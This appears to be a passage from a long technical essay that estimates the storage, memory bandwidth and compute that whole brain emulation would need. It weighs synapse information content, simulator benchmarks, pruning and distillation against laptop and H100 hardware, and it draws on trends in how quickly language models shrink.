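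With 2,000 synapses per neuron and 86 billion possible targets, this gives about 27 bits per synapse, the lowest possible average if neurons chose their partners at random. Real neurons favour their neighbours, which makes their partners easier to predict. If a neuron picked all 2,000 from the nearest million cells, each address would need only about 10 bits. The paper cites a pathway in the mouse hippocampus where about 6% of the possible connections exist, for which the formula gives 5.5 bits. Nobody has a wiring diagram of a whole human brain, so how far it would compress is unknown.

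### Recording the strengths

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) made the best-known measurement of how finely the brain sets a synapse's strength, in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. They used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of rat hippocampus about six thousandths of a millimetre across. In a few places, one axon, the output fibre of a neuron, made two synapses on the same branch of the same receiving cell. Both synapses had received the same spikes from both sides. Size is a good proxy for strength, so if the brain sets strength precisely, the two should have ended up the same size.

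Across 17 such pairs, including some from two other rats, the typical variation in size within a pair was 8%, while synapses in the whole sample varied in size by a factor of 60. About 26 sizes fit into that range if an observer has to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time, so a synapse's strength holds about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26). A stricter standard of 76% gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

Later work points to the same value or a somewhat lower one. Some of the same researchers re-analysed the main block with a different method. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, found 24 sizes, give or take 5, and between 4.1 and 4.6 bits. The lower figure allows for some sizes being more common than others. This was hardly an independent check, because it used ten of the original pairs. Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information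 encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, collected published sizes from several mammals, including humans, and got 2 to 3 bits from the volume or surface area of a synapse's spine. Their method depends on an assumption about how much a spine's size fluctuates, so the difference between 3 and 4.7 bits does not show that rat synapses have more distinguishable sizes.

Storing the lasting strengths of 170 trillion synapses at 4.7 bits each takes 100 terabytes. This leaves out the addresses and the short-lived state that changes with every spike. Adding a 27-bit address for each synapse brings the total to about 4 bytes per synapse and 670 terabytes for the brain, a quarter of the 2.7 petabytes that a straightforward program would use.

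Storing a mind in one byte per synapse, or 170 terabytes in all, would already be ambitious. A synapse's strength takes up about 5 of the 8 bits, which leaves only about 3 for the address of the neuron it connects to. The program would have to work out most of the wiring from rules much shorter than a full list of connections, or drop weak synapses. Either shortcut might change the person.

### What a person remembers

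Some estimates of the brain's memory are far smaller because they count only the information that can be retrieved. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* (2014) notes that an ideal observer could read all the information in each synapse's strength and location. A network of neurons has to retrieve what it stored through its own spikes, and usually recovers less. Sandberg and Bostrom collected estimates of 0.25 to 5 bits per synapse, with associative memory models storing slightly under one. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) gives about one bit per synapse for networks that only have to recognise whether they have encountered something before.

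Adding up the information in individual synapses may slightly underestimate the total. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2024) analyses a model network in which the information held by a group of synapses grows slightly faster than their number, as its 1.1 power. Applying this result to a brain would be a large extrapolation from a simple model.

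Software that emulates a brain is in the position of the ideal observer. It has to reproduce even differences in synaptic strength that are too fine to affect what the person can recall, because those differences still affect which cells fire.

The smallest estimate comes from the psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the physicist behind the energy limit on erasing bits). In 1986 he used memory experiments to estimate how quickly people take in information that they can later show they remember. He got about 2 bits per second of waking time, which adds up to 1.5 × 10⁹ bits after some 36 years, or about 10⁹ bits (125 megabytes) after allowing for forgetting. That is one bit for every 170,000 synapses.

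In 1958, John von Neumann estimated human memory at 10²⁰ bits by assuming that the brain stores every impulse over a lifetime. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* favors Landauer's experimental method because the brain is highly redundant, so a large number of synapses does not prove that all of them add to what a person can remember.

Landauer's estimate doesn't make the emulation any smaller, though his argument about memory is good. He titled a follow-up paper *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). People also see, speak, plan and get angry, and 125 megabytes of remembered facts would be useless without the machinery that does those things. A different design for that machinery might need to store little else about the person, but an emulation finds a memory by sending spikes through the synapses that hold it, so it needs the synapses.

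The three figures measure different things. Identifying the cell a synapse connects to takes 37 bits, and recording the synapse's strength takes 4.7. Landauer's billion bits measure how much a whole person could demonstrate in a test.

### The laptop

The best laptop of 2026 has 128 gigabytes of memory, or about 10¹² bits. That is about 0.006 bits for each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses. The table compares this with the options above.

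| Storage per synapse | What it covers | Whole brain | Laptops' worth of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bytes | Full state, with learning | 5.4 PB | 42,500 |
| 16 bytes | Full state, without learning | 2.7 PB | 21,000 |
| 9 bytes | Wiring only, as a plain list | 1.5 PB | 12,000 |
| 4 bytes | Compressed random wiring and strengths | 670 TB | 5,200 |
| 1 byte | Strengths and a few bits of wiring | 170 TB | 1,300 |
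| 4.7 bits | Strengths only | 100 TB | 780 |
| 0.006 bits | What one laptop can hold | 128 GB | 1 |

The laptop has only 12 bits of memory per neuron, so it could not hold even one 32-bit voltage for each, which would take 344 gigabytes. Landauer's estimate of what a person can be shown to remember, a billion bits, would fit a thousand times over, but the synapses that store those memories in the brain would not fit.

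A faster processor would not change this. Even at one byte per synapse, the mind needs as much fast memory as nine of the server racks described earlier, which together draw about 1.3 megawatts. At 16 bytes, it needs 136 racks and 19 megawatts.

### Trading speed for hardware

Disks hold far more than memory does, so an owner who was willing to wait could keep the mind there. Suppose a 170-terabyte mind sits on a box of solid-state drives attached to a laptop, which reads them at 10 gigabytes per second:

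170 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 10¹⁰ bytes per second = 17,000 seconds ≈ 4.7 hours

If each synapse receives about one spike per second, the program has to fetch every synapse's data about once per simulated second. The mind then runs about 17,000 times slower than a living person, so five seconds of thought take a day and a day takes 47 years. At 16 bytes per synapse, one simulated second would take more than three days.

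The calculation assumes that the program fetches each neuron's 2,000 or so synapses only when that neuron fires. Reading the whole file once per simulated second wouldn't work, because one spike can set off another within milliseconds, and the program has to compute the earlier spikes to determine which cells fire next. Running at full speed takes five million small reads a second, too many for one consumer drive but manageable for a machine with twenty. A cruder program that read the whole file for every simulated millisecond would run 17 million times slower than real time.

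It also assumes very simple neurons. At one byte per neuron, their state takes 86 gigabytes and just fits in the laptop's memory. Five-compartment neurons would have 7 terabytes of state, which would have to go on disk as well, and the program would have to read all of it at every tick of 0.1 milliseconds. Reading alone would take about 80 days per simulated second, though a program that advanced each neuron by several ticks at a time might cut that tenfold.

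Simulating learning wears the flash drives because changes to synapses have to be saved. Consumer drives typically tolerate several hundred complete rewrites, so a program that wrote back every synapse once per simulated second would wear them out in about ten minutes of simulated time. The program could collect changes in memory and write them less often, but the laptop has little memory left for this.

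Sandberg and Bostrom report that in 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated one second of activity in a network with 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on 27 ordinary processors. It took 50 days, about four million times slower than real time. The program regenerated the connections whenever it needed them instead of storing them, which makes the method a poor fit for copying a particular brain.

Adding drives makes the mind faster if they can all be read at once. With 170 one-terabyte drives shared among enough computers to read each at 10 gigabytes per second, a full pass takes 100 seconds. Such a mind would live through at most one day for every hundred days of real time. The equipment would be ordinary consumer hardware and would fit in a room.

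### Whether a slow mind counts as one

A slow emulation is still an emulation by the field's definition. Sandberg and Bostrom require an emulation to produce the same behaviour as the original, "possibly with a speed difference". Every spike has the same causes and effects as it would at full speed. The emulated person would not notice the delay if the virtual surroundings ran equally slowly, and slower surroundings would also need less computing power. An emulated person connected to the real world would notice at once, because a visitor would finish a whole conversation before the emulation had registered the first word.

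If a computer can be conscious, it is hard to see why running slowly would by itself change that. But there is no clear line between a very slow mind and a stored one. The laptop would simulate 31 minutes of life per year, and while it is switched off the person exists only as a stored file.

For a government that wants to limit running minds, the answer depends on the reason for the limit. If the worry is that somebody will staff a company or an army with copies, a copy that does half an hour of work a year is no threat. If the worry is mistreatment, half an hour of agony matters just as much when it takes a year to compute. The owner also has a complete copy of a person and could run it at full speed on a larger machine.

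A simple count of running minds can mislead. The owner of a cluster that can run one mind in real time could store a thousand on disk and run each in short turns. That would count as a thousand minds, though together they would experience no more time than one person does. A single mind running at five times normal speed would count as one but do the work of five. A limit on total simulated time per year would treat these cases more consistently, but a hundred people stored on drives would use none of it.

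## Software savings that keep the brain model intact

Better software can cut the arithmetic in the richer 2025 scenario, with its five-compartment neurons, about fortyfold without changing what the model computes. It saves much less memory: storing numbers in fewer bits cuts memory by about a third, and going further means deleting synapses, which nobody has shown to be safe. All of these techniques keep a model of every neuron, unlike distillation, which trains a smaller network to copy the whole emulation.

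### Skipping idle synapses

Between spikes, the numbers that describe a synapse only decay exponentially towards their resting values. If a value is a distance *d* from rest, its distance *t* milliseconds later is *d* × e^(−*t*/τ), where τ is a constant. An event-driven simulation therefore records the time of each update and computes the new value only when the next spike arrives.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* counts the operations needed to process one arriving spike. Three exponentials take about 25 each, the spike's own effect takes 6, delivering the current takes 2 and bookkeeping takes about 10. The total is 93, which the memo rounds to 100. If the program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, one spike per second requires 100 FLOP/s. Updating the synapse at every tick requires 80,000 FLOP/s, so the saving is 800-fold. At three spikes per second,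 it is about 270-fold.

The saving for the whole simulation is much smaller, because the program still updates every neuron at every tick:

neurons: 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

synapses: 1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 100 = 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

The total is 3.2 × 10¹⁷, a 44-fold reduction from 1.4 × 10¹⁹. Skipping idle neurons would help little, because neurons are hardly ever idle. A neuron with 2,000 synapses that each receive one spike a second gets 2,000 inputs a second, so updating it only when an input arrives saves at most a factor of five compared with updating it at each of 10,000 ticks a second. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations also have no simple formula for jumping ahead, because the cell's channels respond to a voltage that they also change.

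Zanichelli and colleagues also update these neurons on a fixed clock in their event-driven estimates, yet they report savings of several orders of magnitude for every organism. That cannot be right for the richer human scenario, where the neurons would limit the saving to a factor of about 47 even if the synapses needed no computation. Their claim may hold for their simpler scenario, whose neurons need 100 to 1,000 times less arithmetic.

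The memo estimates that a real program would need 10 to 50 times less computation, and describes the lower part of that range as easier to defend. A recalculation roughly supports the range, though the top is slightly too high. If overheads multiply the synapses' share of the computation by nine, the whole simulation still needs 31 times less computation at one spike per second, 18 times less at three and 13 times less at five.

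Overheads this large are plausible. The standard test for simulators is the Potjans–Diesmann microcircuit, the patch of cortex with 77,000 neurons mentioned earlier. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* describes a simulation that divided it among 35,000 parallel threads, each with an average of 2.7 active synapses to process per time step. The paper estimates that the busiest thread had 5 to 14 times the average, depending on how the neurons were grouped, and the other threads had to wait for it.

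Traffic between computers adds to the resources a simulation needs. In Feng and colleagues' whole-brain simulation, spike messages averaged 357 bytes, while network links reach full speed only with messages of several kilobytes. Their program therefore bundles messages going the same way. It has time to do this because spikes in a brain take time to arrive, an average of 76 time steps in their model, so it can send a message early or late without changing when the spike takes effect.

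Event-driven simulation also makes the amount of computation depend on the brain's activity. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that the savings shrink in large, densely connected networks that spike a lot. A chip that simulates a busy region could slow down all the others, so an owner would have to size the machine for the mind's most active moments.

Some chips are designed to work this way. Intel's Hala Point, a research system from 2024, holds 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take 1,300 such systems to hold as many synapses as a human brain has.

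### Simpler neurons

Once the program skips idle synapses, neurons account for about 95% of the remaining arithmetic, or 86% if overheads triple the arithmetic for synapses. Replacing every five-compartment neuron with a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron would then cut the total another six- or sevenfold, to about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The memo gives little weight to simpler neuron models because neurons account for only 2% of the arithmetic, but that figure applies only before the program skips idle synapses.

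Some of that saving may be easy to get. About four-fifths of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which are tiny and have only a few short branches. If one compartment is enough to model each of them, the arithmetic for neurons falls by nearly two-thirds.

Large cortical cells are harder to simplify. The network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate one had about 10 million adjustable parameters. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023) traces most of this complexity to one kind of receptor, called NMDA, which passes current well only when the cell's voltage is already raised. Inputs that arrive close together on a branch can therefore reinforce one another. A network needed five to eight layers to imitate the detailed cell model with NMDA receptors, but only one hidden layer when the receptors were removed,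 even though the model still included all the cell's branches.

*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a much smaller substitute for the same cell. The model keeps about 20 internal values that fade over time, and at each step a small network updates them from their previous state and the incoming spikes. Both teams counted an imitation as good if, 99.1% of the time, it gave a higher chance of a spike to a moment when the cell fired than to a moment when it did not. The new model met this standard with 53,000 parameters, and a version that first adds up neighbouring inputs on each branch needed only 8,000.

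This is a large improvement on 10 million parameters. At two operations per parameter every millisecond, the smallest version needs 1.6 × 10⁷ FLOP/s per neuron, or 1.4 × 10¹⁸ for the whole brain, which is still nearly five times what the five-compartment neurons need. The result matters more if five compartments turn out to be too few, because it suggests that a faithful model of a cortical neuron may need about a thousand times less arithmetic than the 10²¹ FLOP/s estimate assumed.

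Each neuron might also need its own 8,000 parameters. At two bytes each, these would take 1.4 petabytes across the brain, half as much memory as all the synapses in the richer scenario. Neurons of the same type could perhaps share parameters, but Spieler and colleagues fitted only one cell, and that cell was a computer model.

### Fewer bits per number

Most scientific programs store each number in 32 or 64 bits. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers as on 32-bit ones. Storing each synapse's three numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, while keeping its four-byte address, reduces the memory per synapse from 16 bytes to 10.

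A 16-bit number has only about three significant digits. If a program adds a change smaller than a few ten-thousandths of the stored value, rounding discards the change. This is harmless for a synapse's short-lived response to a spike, but it matters for slow learning, where thousands of tiny changes have to add up, and for a neuron whose voltage is close to the firing threshold. The memo therefore proposes keeping 32 bits for those quantities. Another remedy is stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the average is correct.

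In the microcircuit test, *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations* found that a network with 16-bit synapse strengths still passed the usual statistical checks. This is only weak evidence that an emulation could use 16-bit strengths too. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, a review of work on this benchmark, note that the correlations between neurons stay the same even if every strength is replaced by the average for its group. Matching correlations therefore can't show that 16 bits would preserve the individual differences between one person's synapses. The best reason to expect 16 bits to be enough for strengths is the rat hippocampus data, in which synapse size carried less than 5 bits.

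The same simulator stores each synapse in seven bytes: four for strength, one for the spike's delay and two for the address. Two bytes can identify only 65,536 neurons, which is enough because the program sorts synapses into groups by target. At seven bytes each, a human brain's synapses would take 1.2 petabytes, the memory of 15,000 H100s. However, the simulator's synapses never change. In a whole brain, a neuron's 2,000 synapses could also be spread over hundreds of groups, and listing those groups would use up some of the saving.

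### Removing weak synapses

The memo proposes deleting the weakest 50% to 90% of synapses, which would cut memory use by a factor of 2 to 10 and also reduce arithmetic and bandwidth. The idea is attractive because synapse strengths vary widely, by a factor of about 60 in the rat hippocampus. But nobody has tested it on a biologically detailed model, as the memo acknowledges.

A rough calculation suggests that deleting half of the synapses is much safer than deleting 90%. If synapse strengths follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and the 60-fold range covers the middle 95% of them, the weakest half supply about 16% of a neuron's total input and the weakest 90% supply about 60%. A program could strengthen the remaining synapses to make up the loss, but after a 90% cut the neuron would receive fewer, larger inputs. If spikes arrive independently, the random fluctuations in its total input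 would roughly double, which would change when it fires.

Pruning weak synapses could also interfere with learning, because the person may need them to learn something later. An emulation that prunes synapses would have to grow new ones as it runs. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) lists creating and removing synapses efficiently during a simulation as an unsolved problem.

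### Rechecking the chip count

The memo combines these savings to reach its estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s. Claude wrote most of the appendix behind that estimate, so the calculations are worth redoing. The appendix starts with 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 5 petabytes, both including learning. It assumes event-driven synapses and 16-bit numbers in every case, and synapse removal in all but the most pessimistic one.

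| Requirement | H100s in the memo | H100s recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 5,000 | 5,000–10,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | Not a limit | 11,000–33,000 |
| Memory, all synapses kept | 40,000 | 44,000–55,000 |
| Memory, moderate removal (2 PB) | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| Memory, aggressive removal (1 PB) | 10,000 | 12,500 |

The memo's estimate of 5,000 chips for arithmetic counts the gain from 16-bit numbers twice. It halves the number of operations and then divides by the chip's 16-bit speed, which is already double the 32-bit speed. Counting the gain once gives about 10,000 chips. Adding up the parts directly, with a ninefold overhead on the synapses and every synapse's calcium level updated 100 times a second, gives about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 5,000 chips again, and arithmetic is not the limit at either count.

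Bandwidth is a more serious problem than the memo suggests. The memo allows 64 bytes of memory traffic for each spike that arrives at a synapse, or 11 petabytes per second for the whole brain if each neuron fires once per second. Scattered reads and writes reach only 10% to 30% of a chip's peak bandwidth, so the machine needs 36 to 109 petabytes per second of peak bandwidth, or 11,000 to 33,000 H100s. The upper end is fairly close to the number of H100s needed for memory capacity, though the memo describes the bandwidth requirement as well below it. At three spikes per second, bandwidth could easily become the limit.

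In benchmark results collected by Senk and colleagues, one consumer graphics card, the RTX 4090, ran the microcircuit at 3.7 times real-time speed, delivering about 3.5 billion spikes to synapses per second. At that rate, emulating a human brain whose neurons each fire once per second would need 48,000 cards. An H100 has roughly three times the memory bandwidth, so about 15,000 of them might be enough. The benchmark uses the simplest neurons and synapses that never change, so a real emulation would need more.

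The memo also estimates that 20,000 chips could run the mind at up to five times real time, because updating the neurons takes only 11 of the 100 microseconds available per tick, but limited bandwidth probably rules out that speed. With synapse removal at the memo's middle setting, the chips would run it at one to three times real time.

The recalculated range for memory is therefore 12,500 to 55,000 chips, slightly higher than the memo's. Every figure below 44,000 depends on removing synapses.

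### Connections generated on the fly

A simulation can avoid most of its memory use by regenerating each neuron's connections instead of storing them. A pseudo-random number generator always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed, so a program can store one seed per neuron and, whenever that neuron fires, regenerate the same list of targets and strengths, use it and discard it. Izhikevich used this technique in the 2005 simulation, and Knight and Nowotny brought it to graphics chips in 2021.

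Feng and colleagues used a version of this for their 100 trillion synapses. At 16 bytes each, the synapses would have taken 1.6 petabytes, but the 18,432 computers they used had only 1.2 petabytes of fast memory. An earlier machine, built from 345 reprogrammable chips, regenerated the microcircuit's connections, strengths and delays from seeds and simulated it at four times real-time speed.

A short seed cannot regenerate a particular person's wiring. A 64-bit seed can select one of about 2 × 10¹⁹ networks. Even if neurons connect mostly to their neighbours, recording one brain's wiring takes about 10 bits per synapse, or 1.7 × 10¹⁵ bits in all, so there are around 2 to that power possible brains. The chance that any 64-bit seed reproduces somebody's wiring is effectively zero. A seed long enough to specify any given brain would take up about 210 terabytes, as much as a compressed list of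 its connections. Generating the predictable part of the wiring from a rule and storing only the exceptions would not reduce this, because the 10 bits per synapse already allow for that compression.

Learning causes the same difficulty. A program can regenerate a synapse's strength only if it has never changed, and a learning brain changes its synapses all the time. *Multi-GPU SNN Simulation with Static Load Balancing* (2021) compared simulators that store their wiring more or less compactly and found a similar limit. More compact storage doubled the size of network that would fit if synapses were fixed, but hardly mattered if they could learn, because the synapses' own data then filled most of the memory.

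A brain model generated from seeds could match the statistics of a human brain, but it would not hold any particular person's memories. Most progress in building large networks has so far been with this kind. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks* made building a model of the macaque monkey's visual cortex more than ten times faster, but leaves loading real wiring diagrams to future work.

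### Progress on one benchmark

Software gains are hard to measure when each team simulates a different network. Many groups have run the Potjans–Diesmann microcircuit, published in 2014, which makes their results easier to compare. The table gives some of the best results, with energy measured per synaptic event (one spike delivered to one synapse).

| Year | Simulator and hardware | Speed (times real time) | Energy per event (microjoules) |
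|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | NEST, 24 ordinary processors | 0.41 | 9.9 |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 0.05 | 4.4 |
| 2018 | GeNN, one Tesla V100 graphics chip | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| 2022 | NEST, 4 ordinary processors | 1.9 | 0.48 |
| 2022 | CsNN, 345 reprogrammable chips | 4 | 0.28 |
| 2023 | GeNN, one RTX 4090 graphics card | 3.7 | 0.074 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 reprogrammable chips | 20 | 0.048 |
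| 2026 | Four Graphcore AI chips | 22.7 | 0.013 |

NEST and GeNN are programs that run on standard hardware, and SpiNNaker is a machine from the University of Manchester made of many small, low-power processors. The 2026 energy figure covers only the chips, while most of the others cover the whole system, so the latest improvement is smaller than it looks.

SpiNNaker gives the clearest measure of software gains because its chips stayed the same. Its speed rose twentyfold between 2018 and 2019, but the 2019 run used twice as many boards. Energy per event, which accounts for the extra boards, fell about sevenfold. The programmers spread spike processing over more cores and changed the model's starting conditions to avoid an initial burst of spikes.

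On graphics chips, most of the gain came from hardware. Senk and colleagues argue that, other things being equal, speed should rise with the square of the factor by which a chip's features shrink. GeNN's chips went from a 12-nanometre to a 5-nanometre manufacturing process, which predicts a 5.8-fold gain. The measured gain was 6.8-fold, leaving a factor of about 1.2 for software. For NEST on ordinary processors, the same rule predicts a tenfold improvement, but energy per event fell twentyfold, so software and the smaller number of machines may account for the remaining factor of two. These splits are rough because nearly every new result changed the program and the chip together, and old versions of NEST are hard to run on new machines.

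The machines made of reprogrammable chips improved through better hardware design. Between 2022 and 2023, their speed rose fivefold with a tenth as many chips and no change in manufacturing process. The 2023 machine, neuroAIx, had dedicated circuits for updating neurons and a network designed to carry spikes. Better software could not give a laptop the same gain.

The sevenfold gain on SpiNNaker came from fixing software that used the machine badly. Programs that were already mature gained perhaps a factor of two in four or five years. These gains give little reason to expect software alone to shrink a brain simulation by another factor of a hundred, unless somebody finds a way to store far less per synapse.

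The Graphcore chips used for the 2026 record trade memory capacity for speed. Each chip has 1,472 cores, and each core has its own small memory next to it, which makes the chips fast at this task but limits how much they can hold. The microcircuit needed at least four chips to fit, although its synapses took up only a little over half of their memory, and using eight chips reduced the speed to 15.6 times real time. At four chips per 300 million synapses, a human brain would need about 2.3 million chips.

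The microcircuit may be a fair guide to larger networks. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021) argues that larger networks should be easier to simulate relative to their size, because their neurons are less densely connected. But Senk and colleagues report that a model of 32 areas of the macaque's visual cortex, built from adapted versions of the microcircuit, still runs far slower than real time. They note that the best simulators cannot yet handle learning in networks larger than the microcircuit.

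The energy figures give a rough idea of the power a whole brain would need. *Real-time cortical simulations* (2018) reports that the resources a simulation uses are approximately proportional to the number of synaptic events. A human brain with one spike per synapse per second has 1.7 × 10¹⁴ events per second, which would take 2.2 megawatts at the 2026 record and 12.6 megawatts on RTX 4090 cards. To run the same load on 100 watts, a laptop could use only about 0.6 picojoules per event, more than 20,000 times less than the record. The brain itself is about that efficient, using between 0.019 and 0.76 picojoules per event according to Senk and colleagues.

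## Replacing the brain model with a smaller trained network

Even with better software and aggressive removal of synapses, one mind would need some 12,500 H100s. Distillation drops the synapses and trains a much smaller artificial network to do what the brain model does. The network's internal structure need not resemble a brain's. AI developers already use this method to make smaller versions of their large models that cost less to run, so it is the most likely software route to a mind that fits on a laptop.

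### Copying spikes and copying behaviour

In ordinary distillation, a developer feeds the same text to a large model (the teacher) and a small one (the student). The developer then adjusts the student's parameters, the numbers that training sets, until its predictions match the teacher's. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, so the student learns which other words were likely as well as the one the teacher chose. A cruder method trains the student only on text the teacher generated.

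Engineers could replace the emulation with trained networks one region at a time. They would run the full model, record every spike entering and leaving a region, and train a network to turn the same incoming spikes into the same outgoing ones. Then they would replace the region with the network and move on to the next. This is easier in an emulation than in a living brain, because the engineers can record every cell, stimulate any of them, and rerun the same moment as often as they like. Each region would have to contain many neurons, though, because even the compact network that Spieler and colleagues fitted to a single cortical cell takes more arithmetic than a five-compartment model of the cell. Any saving therefore has to come from groups of neurons that do overlapping work.

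Errors could build up as engineers replace more of the brain model, because a network trained on spikes from its original neighbours will later receive slightly different spikes from their replacements. Retraining the replacements together could limit this. Each replacement also has to change with experience as the original tissue would have, so the recordings need to cover weeks of learning.

The alternative is to ignore the inside of the brain and train one network on what the emulated person says and does in response to what they see and hear. This is simpler, and the student can have any design that runs well on a laptop. But behaviour supplies far less information. If a neuron spikes once a second on average and the timing matters to the nearest millisecond, its spikes carry at most about 11 bits a second, which makes 10¹² bits a second for the whole brain. Speech carries a few tens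 of bits a second, say 40. The lasting strengths of the brain's synapses come to about 100 terabytes, or 8 × 10¹⁴ bits, and the least time each channel would need to convey that much is:

spikes: 8 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 10¹² = 800 seconds, or 13 minutes

speech: 8 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 40 = 2 × 10¹³ seconds, or about 630,000 years

Real recordings would take longer than either figure, because spikes and words are partly predictable and a recording provides no information about a synapse while the neuron that feeds it is silent.

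A copy trained on behaviour doesn't have to recover every synapse, only whatever affects what the person does. But it can learn a memory only if something brings that memory up during recording. Engineers could run many copies of the emulation in parallel, or restart it from the same moment a thousand times and count how often each reply occurs to get something like a language model's probabilities. At the estimated $40,000 an hour for a full emulation, recording one year of life, which the emulated person would have to live through, would cost $350 million.

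### How fast AI models shrink

The best evidence that trained networks can shrink quickly comes from language models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimated that one top gaming graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. In its data, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 31% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters. A year later, Google's Gemma 2 scored 36% with 27 billion, a 67-fold reduction. Users who compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them rated the two similarly. If an emulation's memory shrank at the same pace, it would go from 21,000 laptops' worth to one laptop's worth in about two and a half years.

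Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates the graphics-card estimate to August 2025 and contains no newer one for consumer hardware. More recent comparisons cover all open-weight models, which anyone can download, including many too big for a home computer. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December.

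*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracked the best open model that would run at a usable speed on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory. Its score on an index of several benchmarks rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, though the memory stayed the same. The article describes this as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but the index has no natural zero, so a score of 40 doesn't mean twice the intelligence of a score of 20. Much of the gain came from better training and from storing most parameters in about two bits each. Some came from designs that use only a small part of the network for each word. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model that scored 47, has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion at a time. As with skipping idle synapses, the machine still has to store the parameters it isn't using.

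Benchmark scores probably overstate small models' abilities. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer than 6 to 12 months. A likely example in its data is Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, with 14 billion parameters, which slightly beat the 2023 GPT-4 on the science questions ten months later, but users rated it clearly lower. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an April 2026 article in the newsletter Interconnects, argues that larger open models also keep up on key benchmarks but not in varied, open-ended work.

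*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price companies charged to run a language model with a given benchmark score also fell, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and late 2025. Part of that fall came from cheaper chips and competition between sellers. To remove these effects, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which many firms can sell at close to cost, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. About a factor of 3 a year remained, which they attribute to better algorithms. The overall rate ranged from 1.7 for the least capable models to 31 for the most capable, and was about half as fast when they included models that were not the cheapest at their level. The factor of 3 is the one to use for a mind on a laptop, because the larger figure includes better chips, and a forecast that also counts them separately would count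 them twice.

The third trend is a fall in the computation needed for training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They measured how much extra training computation raised capability within three families of Meta's Llama models, and used the result to estimate how much less computation newer models needed to reach the same level. Their central estimate is a sixfold fall each year, with a range from no fall to fiftyfold. The range is wide mainly because the estimates from the three families differed greatly. The single scale also ignores differences between models that are good at different things, and its benchmarks are weighted towards mathematics and reasoning.

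This number is weak evidence of how small a mind could get. Developers train a model once, and a model trained with a sixth of the computation may be just as large as its predecessor and need just as much computation to run. Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, because the student's training run doesn't include the teacher's computation. For an emulation, reducing the computation needed for training would mostly affect who could make a compressed copy.

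### A constant score and a constant person

Gemma 2 does about as well as GPT-4 on the same tests, but it is a different model rather than a smaller copy, and its users generally accept that its style and knowledge differ. The AI trends show how quickly somebody finds a small network that is good enough at a given task. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes from this, as a point for policy, that any capability that appears at the frontier is likely to be widely available within a year. A compressed person has to meet a stricter standard, because it has to act like one particular individual.

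An emulation also lacks what may be the main cause of the AI trend. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that most of the threefold yearly gain in the efficiency of running models comes from distillation. As the large teacher models improve, the small models trained on them reach levels that used to require a large model. The essay's author reports no experience training language models, but Gundlach and colleagues also suggest distillation as a possible reason prices fall fastest for the most capable models. An emulation's teacher is a person, who doesn't improve every year in this sense. Engineers could repeat the distillation later with better methods, but the essay argues that gains from tuning a program to its hardware eventually reach a limit. For example, nobody can store a parameter in less than one bit.

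Engineers could avoid part of this problem by using an ordinary AI model for language, vision and general reasoning, and training a smaller part on the emulation to supply the person's memories and character. The general part would then benefit from the fast trend. How well this would work depends on whether a person's character can be separated from the way they see and reason, and nobody knows whether it can. If the personal part captured too little of the person, the result would resemble the language model trained on somebody's diary.

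Memories seem hard to compress. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested language models on 1,400 factual questions, many of them very obscure, such as the year a little-known institution was founded. A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem without having stored it, but not a founding year. Among 93 open-weight models of known size, size alone explained about 91% of the variation in scores. If facts compressed as well as reasoning skills do, newer models should know more than older ones of the same size. Across 100 models with known release dates, the improvement over time was about a tenth of the predicted rate and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

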